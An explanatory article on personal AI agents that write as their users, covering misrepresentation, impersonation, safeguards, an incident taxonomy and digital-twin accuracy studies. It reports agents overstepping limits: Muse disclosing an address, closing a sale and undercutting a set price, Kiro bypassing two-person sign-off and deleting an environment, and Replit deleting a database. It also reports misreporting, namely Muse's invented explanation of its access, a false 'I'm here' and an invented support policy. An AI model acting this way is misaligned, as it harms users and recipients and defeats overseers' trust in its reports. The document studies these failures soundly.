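# Personal AI agents that speak for their users: misrepresentation, impersonation and safeguards

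## What does it mean for an AI agent to act as a person's avatar?

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for one person, the user, using that person's accounts, data or permissions. It may rebook a flight, chase a refund or move a meeting, and much of this work involves writing to a recipient, which may be a person or an online service. Some personal agents write under their own name, as a secretary would. Others, called avatar agents, write in the first person or from the user's own account, so that their messages look like any other message from the user.

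The word "avatar" also has looser uses. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) mentions that users can create an avatar for their agent, meaning a character for the agent itself. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any persistent agent that represents a user's goals, values and constraints across tasks and over time. Such an agent could still sign every letter as the user's assistant. The narrower case, in which the agent speaks as the person, is the one that matters here.

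### From suggested replies to stand-ins

The idea of software acting for its user is older than today's language models. In *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), the computer scientist Pattie Maes described an email assistant that tracked how its user handled mail and calculated a confidence score for its prediction of the right next step. The user set two thresholds for this score. Above the lower one, the program suggested the step, and above the higher one, it acted by itself. In 2015, Google brought suggestions to a mass audience with Smart Reply, which offered email users a few short answers to tap.

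Social scientists then studied how such help affects communication between people. *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), by Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy, provides the definition this research usually uses, which is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. The paper treats autonomy, the degree to which the system works without the sender's supervision, as one of several dimensions on which such tools differ. Autonomy was low in the familiar cases, where a person had something to say to someone, software worked on the wording, and the person pressed send.

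Avatar agents are at the far end of that dimension, and the levels before them differ in who writes the message and who decides to send it.

| Step | Who words the message | Who decides to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a reply | The system offers wordings and the user picks one | The user |
| Drafting a message | The system writes and the user edits | The user |
| Sending after approval | The agent | The user, on seeing the finished text |
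| Sending unasked | The agent | The agent, within limits the user chose earlier |
| Standing in at a meeting or for a decision | The agent, as the conversation unfolds | The agent, for the whole occasion |

The biggest change comes at the fourth step. Until then, the user has at least had a chance to read the words, but afterward the recipient may learn what the user has "said" before the user does. Standing in is harder still, because nobody can approve in advance an answer to a question that nobody foresaw, so the agent has to guess what the user would say. One attempt to improve that guess is a digital twin, a language model given detailed information about one real person in order to answer as that person would. Researchers have measured how often digital twins guess well.

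Smart Reply only suggested messages, whereas a personal agent often writes them as a step in some other task. For example, a user who wants a cheaper internet bill may have an agent that writes to the provider to ask for one. The user may never have thought about what that message should say.

Wu and colleagues describe a similar four-level progression for decisions in general. At L0 the agent automates fragments of work while the user stays involved in both the work and the decisions. At L1 it runs longer workflows, but the user still steers the key choices. At L2 it takes routine decisions and the user steps in at a few checkpoints. At L3 it handles everything within an agreed domain, and the user audits afterwards, settles disputes and changes the policy. An agent can operate at different levels in different domains, so a person might let it book restaurants at L3 but keep it at L1 for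 family letters. Wu and colleagues hold that the user should be able to revise the goals and revoke the delegation at every level.

They also propose a score for progress along this road, the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP

U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the burden of supervision on the user, compared with a baseline in which people do the work without the agent, and λ sets how heavily that burden counts. Extra supervision lowers the score unless it raises the value of the result. This reflects why people want agents that ask less often, since approving forty emails a day is work. But the formula measures value to the user, using measures such as task success and perceived usefulness, and has no separate term for misleading a recipient about what the user thinks. An agent that misstates its user's opinion to a neighbour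 but gets the errand done could score well.

### How a personal agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot send anything by itself, so a second program, called the harness, runs it in a loop. In each round, the harness gives the model the task, the recent messages, some notes about the user and a list of available tools. The model returns either plain text or a request in a fixed format, such as a request to send an email with specific wording to a specific address. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task ends or the agent needs something from the user. Wu and colleagues divide this cycle into perception, planning, decision and execution, all of which draw on a persistent memory.

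That memory usually sits outside the model, as stored notes from which the harness picks whatever seems relevant. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the company's agent starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and learns how the user likes to work. Wu and colleagues call systems that rely heavily on such notes brittle for tasks that involve acting, because the notes never cover everything, preferences shift with context, and people are inconsistent. When a relevant note is missing, the model can still write a fluent sentence, and the reader may see no sign of the gap.

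To act in an account, an agent needs a credential, often an access token that the service checks before letting software in. Where no direct connection exists, the agent can open the website in its own browser and sign in much as the user would. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's agents can now do this through a password manager. If the agent sends a message from the user's mailbox, the message carries the user's name and address, so the recipient cannot tell from the sender line alone whether the user typed it, approved it or never saw it.

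Permissions limit what the agent can do, and they apply at several points. When connecting a mailbox, the user may allow reading only, or reading and sending. Before the agent acts, the harness may stop and ask the user. Some companies add a separate checker. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs on the same machine as Muse but is kept separate from it. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it, and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before the agent acts. Many products also keep an action log, which records what the agent did, when, with whose permission and based on what information, though few logs need to include all four.

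Together these settings define which actions, data, people, sums and period the agent's permission covers. Delegation, in the strict sense, means giving an agent permission to do stated things on the user's behalf while it remains identifiable as the agent. An avatar agent's permission may be just as clearly defined, but it falls outside this definition because the recipient cannot readily identify it as the agent.

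### What was on offer in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for them. Meta's examples include selling a car for more and lowering a bill. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* reported that Muse can send emails "autonomously", but Meta says Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. This places its handling of email at the third step of the table. Negotiation is harder to place because every counter-offer is a new statement in the user's name, and Meta does not specify in its announcement whether the user approves each one or only the final deal.

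OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and follows up across ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Keverenge (2026) reported at the launch, in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, that background research uses read-only tools and that users can write Custom Rules to block particular actions or require approval for them. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In one example from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* includes the heading "Dots are an extension of you". This is marketing, but it blurs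 the line between agent and user, since an extension of a person is not a separate party whom a recipient could question.

Facebook Marketplace's automatic replies do far less. When a buyer asks whether an item is available, Meta's AI can draft and send an answer using the listing's description, availability, pickup location and price. The seller can switch the replies on, preview them and edit them while creating the listing, so the seller gives approval before any buyer has written, and approves a kind of answer more than any single exchange. This tool can therefore reach the fourth step, while Muse, which has much wider powers, stops at the third.

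OpenClaw is open-source software that people can run on their own machines, so the user, rather than a company, is in charge of it. Meta modelled Muse on it, according to Fox Business. *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users* describes it as an OpenAI-supported project that connects several hardware and software tools and needs much less human intervention than a chatbot. Wu and colleagues cite it as an example of explicit configuration, in which settings specify the agent's values, constraints, memory policies and the tools it can use. What it can do in the user's name depends on the accounts the user connects and the limits the user sets, and there are no company defaults to fall back on if the user configures it carelessly.

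Wu and colleagues also mention Cue, whose makers envision agents with their own email address, phone, computer and wallet. An agent writing from its own address is much more likely to be recognised as an agent than one writing from its user's address. Whether a product is an avatar agent can therefore depend on which account it uses, and the same product may change category when it switches accounts.

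Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but does not trust commercial agents with his email or bank details. He warned that they might "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do".

### Content, authority and source

Going beyond scope is only one way for a message to go wrong. Take an invented case. Ruth is selling a desk and has told her agent to answer questions about it. Her neighbour Tom writes to ask about the desk and, in passing, what she makes of the new parking plan for their street. The agent replies from Ruth's account:

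> Hi Tom, I'm in favour of the parking plan and will vote for it on Thursday.
> The desk is yours for £40, come and get it on Saturday. Ruth

The content of the first line is wrong. The agent had a note that Ruth once complained about finding a space, and the model turned that complaint into support for the plan, although she has not made up her mind. A message's content is right when it matches what the user thinks, knows or intends.

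The problem in the second line is authority. Ruth let the agent answer questions about the desk, but not agree a price. Even if she would have taken £40, the agent had no permission to close the sale. Authority covers statements as well as promises. Even if Ruth had favoured the parking plan, she might not have wanted to tell Tom. Authority can also depend on other people. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent acting for a project manager may postpone an internal launch and notify the teams affected, but it cannot revise a promise to customers on the sales team's behalf, because the manager does not have that authority either.

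The third fault concerns the source, meaning who Tom believes is speaking. He sees Ruth's address, the word "I" and her name at the bottom, and concludes that Ruth wrote to him. Disclosure, which means telling a recipient that an AI system wrote the message or is acting for the user, would correct that belief. It would not fix the other two faults, though Tom might then think of checking with Ruth. Similarly, if Ruth had told the agent to accept anything above £30, the sale would be authorised, but the line about the parking plan would still be false.

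The first two faults are forms of misrepresentation, in which the user's own agent gives others a false picture of the user's views, facts, intentions or commitments. (Contract lawyers use the word more narrowly, for a false statement that leads someone to enter an agreement.) Impersonation is when a human or machine passes as a person without that person's permission. A stranger who broke into Ruth's account and sent Tom the same two lines would be impersonating her. Ruth's agent did not impersonate her, because it had her permission to write from the account, even though Tom's mistake about who was writing is the same in both cases.

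Developers' tests do not cover the three faults evenly. For dots, OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer, a second model that can block an action, on six kinds of problem. Three concern authority: sending or publishing content beyond the user's instructions, entering agreements without sufficient approval, and misreading whether the user had authorised something at all. The others concern private data, destructive actions and the misuse of access. None specifically covers a reply that the user asked for but that gets their opinion wrong, or a recipient who does not know that software wrote the reply. Such a reviewer might well block the sale of Ruth's desk but allow the sentence about the parking plan.

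## How does an agent come to say things its user never approved?

The invented sale of Ruth's desk has a close counterpart in real life. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Meta's Muse deal with the buyers. Muse accepted a stranger's offer, sent him the address and told him, from Robb's account, that Robb was there. Robb was out, and he learned that there was a buyer only late that night, after the man had come to his building, waited outside and left without the keyboard.

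Several outlets followed the story, and Meta reviewed the activity with Robb, so the permission behind each message is clearer than usual in such cases.

### The keyboard sale, message by message

The trouble started when Robb first let Muse into his Marketplace profile and gave it "always allow" permission, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. From then on, Muse could send Marketplace messages unasked instead of waiting for his approval, which is how Meta says it handles email. Robb thought the permission covered answers to enquiries, and that Muse would still check with him before giving out his address or accepting an offer.

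Muse had the address because Robb had entered it as the pickup location, and it sent the address when the buyer asked. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) adds that Robb said he learned, while reviewing the activity with Meta, that the standing permission covered a reply template that already contained the address. If so, Muse may not have had to infer anything at this point, because the template supplied the address. A seller who enters a pickup location presumably expects some buyer to see it eventually, but Robb had not expected Muse to choose which buyer would see it and when.

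When Muse accepted the offer, it had the listing, the buyer's price (a "lowball price", in Robb's words) and permission to reply, and "Yes, you can have it for that" counts as a reply. Permission to use a channel, such as Marketplace messages, does not distinguish between telling a buyer that the keyboard is available and selling it to him. Muse seems to have treated closing the deal as part of handling the enquiry. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, an analysis for the security firm Malwarebytes, warns that an agent may take permission to reply automatically as permission to share sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting. Agency law determines whether such an acceptance binds the seller.

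The buyer then reached the building at around 9:15 in the evening and wrote several times, according to a message Muse later sent to Robb, who posted a screenshot of it. At 9:27 Muse replied that Robb was there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives these times, which fit the wait of about 20 minutes that the Guardian reported after reviewing messages from the exchange.

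The 9:27 message, "Yep, I'm here!", would have been wrong under any permission, because it made a claim about where Robb was that neither the listing nor the pickup address could support. Muse described it to Robb as "my auto-reply", which could mean that a stock answer went out at a bad moment or that the model wrote what a seller with an agreed pickup would normally write. Robb could not have believed he had allowed this particular answer, since he did not know anyone had asked the question.

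Before Muse told Robb about any of this, it wrote to the buyer again from his account to apologise and suggest trying again on a different day. Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him.

Muse made a clearer mistake with another item Robb was selling. He had set a minimum price, and Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Muse had the right information and a clear instruction, and the "always allow" setting doesn't explain the mistake, however it is interpreted. A hint like this can cost the seller money even if he never confirms it, because a buyer who expects him to go lower has little reason to offer more. When Grantham-Philips asked about it, Meta acknowledged the error but did not comment further.

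Meta's answer about the keyboard sale was less direct. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in earlier reports of this kind, Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already at the building. After the review, EconoTimes reported, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". By then Robb was objecting to the controls themselves, which let the agent give out his address and arrange a visit without asking him to confirm.

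Both men can be right. Robb did grant a permission, and it may have covered all the messages, but he didn't imagine it would bring a stranger to his door. According to Robb, Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer, which suggests that the company thinks the way it asked was partly at fault. Robb and the buyer made amends. Robb later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, though he says he might turn it back on one day.

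### What 695 incidents record

Robb and Singleton disagreed, in effect, about whether the settings or the user's understanding determine the limits of a permission. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies failures between people and AI agents, defines a boundary violation as an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The keyboard sale meets that definition, whatever the settings allowed. One drawback is that a user who clicks through a perfectly clear prompt can also end up with a "violation". The definition is still the more useful test for studying misrepresentation, because the recipient gets the same unauthorised message either way.

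The Carnegie Mellon University researchers started from 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They found 950 distinct candidates by searching for product names, the collections' "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They read the linked news reports and dropped 255 cases, for example because the system was not an agent or no failure had occurred, which left 695. From these they derived 12 kinds of failure, which they call modes. They assigned each incident every mode its sources supported, so one incident can appear in several rows below.

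They also sorted the incidents by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led, and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or looked at what the agent had done.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent does or reaches more than the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
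| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or other people | 114 | 38 |
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
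| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop the action | 6 | 54 |
| Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 43 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | The user comes to rely on the agent for support or judgment | 49 | 5 |
| Overextended authority | A permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person does not work | 25 | 17 |
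| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Limited visibility | The user cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |

Boundary violation is the largest group, with 261 incidents, and unclear agent role accounts for 88. Many of these incidents do not involve an agent speaking for someone. In one boundary violation, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. Many of the unclear-role cases involve chatbots that misdescribed themselves, such as those on Meta's AI Studio that claimed to be licensed therapists.

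All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but Wang and colleagues' main finding is that each takes a different form as autonomy rises, because the agent does more work between the points where the user is involved. At low autonomy, a boundary violation is usually in a single output, which the user can review and reject. If Robb had asked a chatbot to draft a reply and it had written "Yep, I'm here!", he would have deleted the line. At high autonomy, the agent moves between applications and people and makes the intermediate decisions itself, so the user may discover the violation only after it has happened.

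Confusion about the agent's role also changes as agents become more autonomous. In a direct conversation, the person who wrongly believes a chatbot is human or qualified is usually the one who acts on that belief. A more autonomous agent can leave outsiders unsure what role it is acting in and on whose authority. Robb's buyer went to Robb's building because of messages from Robb's account, and he had no access to the settings that produced them. Wang and colleagues note that in high-autonomy incidents the person who delegates, the person harmed and the person who has to put things right are often three different people. The harm is also harder to reverse. The buyer now knows where Robb lives, and that can't be undone in the way that a company can take down a false statement.

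The pattern is clearest for failures that people see too late to stop, where 54 of the 60 incidents are in the high group. Boundary violations don't follow this pattern and make up about 38 percent of the incidents in each group. Autonomous agents could still overstep more often than simple chatbots do, despite these similar shares.

These counts cannot support that conclusion, or any other about how often agents fail in use, because they are shares of documented incidents. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks in which an agent stayed within its limits, which is large and which no incident collection records. Meta counts more than 3.5 million new Marketplace listings a day in the United States and Canada, and Arntz cites a report that people downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week. The single case of a stranger at someone's door could reflect a very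 rare fault or a fairly common one.

Documented cases are also a skewed sample. Wang and colleagues expect severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism to be over-represented, and failures that companies catch internally to be mostly missing. Robb's case reached the news after his post about it spread widely, but many sellers have no such audience. Misstatements that nobody notices are probably the least visible, because if Tom believes what Ruth's agent wrote about the parking plan, neither of them has anything to report.

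The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fitted the existing modes, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so some of the contrast between low and high autonomy may reflect differences between old and new products. The researchers copied the collections on 17 June 2026, before Muse or OpenAI's dots existed, so the figures don't include the personal agents that most people now use.

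The taxonomy is better read as a list of what can go wrong, and Wang and colleagues name one likely gap in it. None of their incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, as when a seller's agent haggles with a buyer's. In such cases, a person may not know whose side the other agent is on. They think this is the case most likely to need a thirteenth mode.

### Where the overreach comes from

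An agent that is allowed to read an address and send messages can send the address to someone. Each permission looks harmless when the user grants it, but together they make the disclosure possible. A human assistant who knows where the boss lives usually understands without being told that this isn't permission to tell callers. Software needs explicit instructions, and a permission that names only the data and the channel doesn't specify who may receive the data. Arntz advises users to check who can receive information from the agent, because "anyone who messages me" is a much larger group than "people I approve".

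Some of the data may belong to other people. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote, and they may never have agreed to this. Users can also be wrong about what an agent can access. Wang and colleagues describe a Snapchat chatbot that told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced new controls for macOS because agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

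Loosely worded goals cause similar problems. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent that worked in a web browser, to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. He wanted a list, but "find" can also mean "get", and the agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent that could only report would have answered the same request with a list. The vague wording mattered because Operator's permissions let it act on the wrong reading. "Handle the enquiries about my keyboard" has the same defect, because an agent could take it as permission to complete a sale.

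A stranger case from their collection involves an agent built on OpenClaw. The agent submitted a change to a software project, which rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up the project's maintainer, a volunteer, and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Its task was to contribute code. It is hard to imagine a user who would have thought this included attacking the maintainer who rejected the change, even if the attack might be seen as a step towards getting code accepted. Robb's agent at least kept to selling a keyboard, while this one took up a subject its user had never raised and publicly accused a real person.

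Agents also fill gaps with plausible statements, such as "Yep, I'm here!" in reply to a buyer at the door. A clearer example comes from the coding company Cursor, whose AI support agent signed its replies "Sam". When customers asked about a login bug, the agent said the behaviour was intended under a policy of one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. Customers took the reply for an official statement because it came through the official channel, and some reportedly cancelled. People have a similar reason to trust a message that an agent sends from its user's own account.

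An agent can even invent statements about its own conduct. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reports that Jason Aten, a columnist for the magazine Inc., was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host when Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column. It also flagged a message from his editor. Aten says he had never let Muse read his messages. When he asked how it had seen them, it replied that it had read the notifications on his Mac. Meta disputes that Muse could have read his messages without his consent, because a user would have to switch on both an Apple setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse.

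The software developer Manton Reece tested part of this on his own computer. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) reports that when he added code to one of his apps to open the Mac's message database, the system blocked it. When he tried to go through another app that might have the necessary access, the system displayed a warning that Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse's explanation of the notifications was made up and that Meta was probably right about the permission, though he could not establish what had happened. Whoever is right about the access, users cannot rely on an agent's own account of why it said something. The minute-by-minute times in Robb's case come from such an account, so it matters more that the Guardian looked at the messages themselves.

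Permissions can also last beyond the purpose they were given for. Robb chose "always allow" while setting up Muse, before any buyer had written, and the choice then applied to every buyer and every kind of reply. In a more serious case, from December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed two people to sign off, but the engineer's access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon had given the access to a person in a particular role, but Kiro used it to carry out a decision that the engineer never made and that appeared in the system as the engineer's own.

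An agent may keep information after its user withdraws permission to access it. Grantham-Philips reported that OpenAI lets users stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but that this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told her that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. A remark Ruth made in the spring about parking could therefore still appear in a reply in the autumn, after she had cut off access to the source and forgotten the remark.

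The $100 error does not quite fit any of these explanations, because the limit was explicit and current. Wang and colleagues offer one that does. Users often type their limits alongside their other instructions, and the model weighs a prohibition against everything else in its input, so it can still break the prohibition. In July 2025 a coding agent from the firm Replit deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to make no changes at all. If the program that sends the messages enforced a minimum price, it would stop a lower offer whatever the model wrote, provided it could recognise the offer in the text. Robb's new rule, never to agree to a pickup without asking him, was another typed instruction and so had the same weakness.

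## How well can an agent predict what a particular person would say?

Matt Robb could state his minimum price, but where no instruction covers a question, an agent has to guess its user's answer. Researchers test such guesses with digital twins, mostly because market research and social science would save money if a twin could answer in place of its human. Each twin works from a persona, a description of the person that may contain a few demographic facts or a whole interview transcript. The twin and the human answer the same questions, and the researchers compare their answers.

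### Where the 85 percent comes from

The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on current issues. To create a "twin" of each person, the researchers put the full transcript, 6,491 words on average, into a language model's prompt. The twins and the humans then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as religion, family, race and public policy. The twins picked the same answer as their human 68.85% of the time.

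People do not fully agree with themselves either. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answer 81.25% of the time. The team divided one figure by the other:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 ≈ 0.85

Dividing by people's own consistency makes sense, because a twin can't reliably predict an answer that its human changes within a fortnight. But the ratio makes weak predictions look stronger than they are. Random guessing matched 27% of answers, which gives a ratio of 0.33, and twins given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. Twins based on two-hour interviews scored 0.14 higher.

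In November 2026 the team published a rerun with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and added a baseline that predicted the sample's most common answer for everybody. This baseline matched 59.3% of answers. Twins given demographic facts did about as well (60.4%), twins given the interview reached 69.4%, and twins given both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions reached 72.8%. When asked again two weeks later, the participants matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

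Always guessing the most common answer would score 0.75 by the 2024 method, even though that guess is the same for everyone. A fairer measure counts only the improvement over that guess. The participants' own consistency was 20.2 points above it, and the best-informed twins gained 13.5 of those points, or two-thirds. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn what an individual thinks. Five of the researchers have founded or hold shares in companies that simulate people, though the study's design, data collection and first analyses predate the companies.

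Park and colleagues also looked at how the interviews helped. For about one survey question in ten, the transcript contained the answer, and for about four in ten it contained relevant information the model could reason from. A participant who mentioned being a full-time student, for example, probably had no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on what similar people tend to say. Condensing the transcripts into bullet points lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, to 68.7%, which is encouraging for personal agents because their memory usually consists of similar notes.

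### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues, a team based mainly at Columbia University, reached a much less favourable result in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, thinking skills and economic choices. The researchers put all of a person's answers into the prompt, then invited the real people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They registered 164 outcomes in advance, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

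New studies are important tests because a model's training data may include descriptions of famous experiments. The twins showed a strong effect on a classic test of whether people stick with a default option, but did not reproduce it on a new test of the same tendency.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

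If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the team also calculated the correlation across people, which is high when people who gave higher answers have twins that did too.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
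| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With no information about the person, the model came within 0.014 of the 0.748 result. The difference between the full record and the 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant.

Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people's answers to a question often lie close together. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that answer 3 for both are one point off each time, so their accuracy is 0.83, but their answers don't distinguish the two people. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are equally accurate and also put the two people in the right order. On the real version of this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

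For an agent that speaks for someone, the correlation matters more because it depends on whether the agent would answer differently for different people. An average of 0.2 is weak, about the same as the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. The 2024 interview study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. Typical answers vary from question to question, so a twin can do well on that measure by predicting the typical answer to each one.

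The Columbia team also found five consistent ways in which the twins differed from their human counterparts. Park and colleagues checked for similar distortions in their 2026 rerun and got partly different results.

| Distortion | Twins with 500 survey answers (GPT-4.1) | Simulations with interview and survey (Claude Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Answers closer to those of the model without a persona than to the person's | Matched the person on 73% of answers and the model without a persona on 64% |
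| Stereotyping | Answers closer to those of a demographics-only persona than to the person's | Agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction |
| Unequal accuracy | Better for people with more education, more income and moderate views | Education and income gaps under 3 points, no larger than in people's own consistency |
| Ideological bias | More trusting of people and more favourable to technology than the humans | Almost no lean to the left or right |
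| Excessive rationality | Near-perfect knowledge and more textbook choices than humans make | No improvement in games played for money |

The last row matters most for agents that negotiate. Participants played five games for real money, such as dividing a sum with another player. None of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than the sample average, and interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. The simulated choices were also closer than the real ones to those that would earn the most money. Ruth might sell a neighbour the desk cheaply, but an agent that predicts her choices this way could insist on a higher price than she would.

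### Taking out the average answer

To find out what a model predicts about a person beyond the usual answer, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, removed the average before scoring. They treat each answer to an item, meaning one survey question, as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item mean is the average human answer to the question, and the other three terms add up to the person's deviation from it. Noise is the part of the deviation that changes when the same person answers the same question again. The person signal is a stable tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people to almost every question. The person-by-item signal is also stable but is specific to one person and one question, as when someone who likes most changes in the neighbourhood can't stand one of them.

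In an invented example, Ruth, Tom and another neighbour, Ana, rate their support for a cycle lane and for later pub hours from 0 to 100, then rate both again a month later. Both times, the average is 50 for the cycle lane and 60 for the pub hours.

| Person and proposal | First answer | Second answer | Deviation in first answer | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise in first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
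| Ruth, cycle lane | 40 | 30 | −10 | +5 | −20 | +5 |
| Tom, cycle lane | 65 | 75 | +15 | +5 | +15 | −5 |
| Ana, cycle lane | 45 | 45 | −5 | −10 | +5 | 0 |
| Ruth, pub hours | 80 | 90 | +20 | +5 | +20 | −5 |
| Tom, pub hours | 50 | 50 | −10 | +5 | −15 | 0 |
| Ana, pub hours | 50 | 40 | −10 | −10 | −5 | +5 |

Ruth gave the cycle lane 40 and then 30. The midpoint, 35, stands for her stable view, which is 15 below the average, so her first answer contains +5 of noise. Her stable view of the pub hours is 85, which is 25 above the average. The mean of −15 and +25 is her person signal, +5, and this leaves −20 for the cycle lane in particular. Her first answer is therefore 50 + 5 − 20 + 5 = 40. (With real data, the researchers estimate the size of each part statistically from thousands of answers.)

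A predictor that gives everybody 50 and 60 is off by 11.7 points on average, an accuracy of 88 out of 100. But it predicts that Ruth is neutral about a cycle lane she opposes. Adding her person signal, which is her general tendency to approve of things, moves the prediction further from her view, to 55. The prediction falls on the correct side of neutral only when the person-by-item signal is added.

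Twin-2K-500 makes this split possible for real answers because participants answered 49 suitable items twice, typically about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues found that noise made up 38.8% of the variance (a measure of spread) in deviations, the person signal 6.4% and the person-by-item signal 54.8%. No predictor can explain the noise, so any twin could explain at most 61.2% of the variance. The dataset's own twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.28%.

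In the Columbia studies, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 4.44% of the variance with the full persona, 2.19% with demographics and 0.10% with an empty persona. The 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, so the effect is about the same size in both analyses. The predictions contained some information specific to each person. When the researchers gave each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times, the explained variance never rose above 0.036%.

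Most of what the twins missed was specific to the question. In Twin-2K-500, they recovered about a third of the differences between people that hold across questions (the person signal), but only a tenth of the differences specific to a particular question (the person-by-item signal). The person-by-item signal is 8.5 times as large as the person signal, and the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

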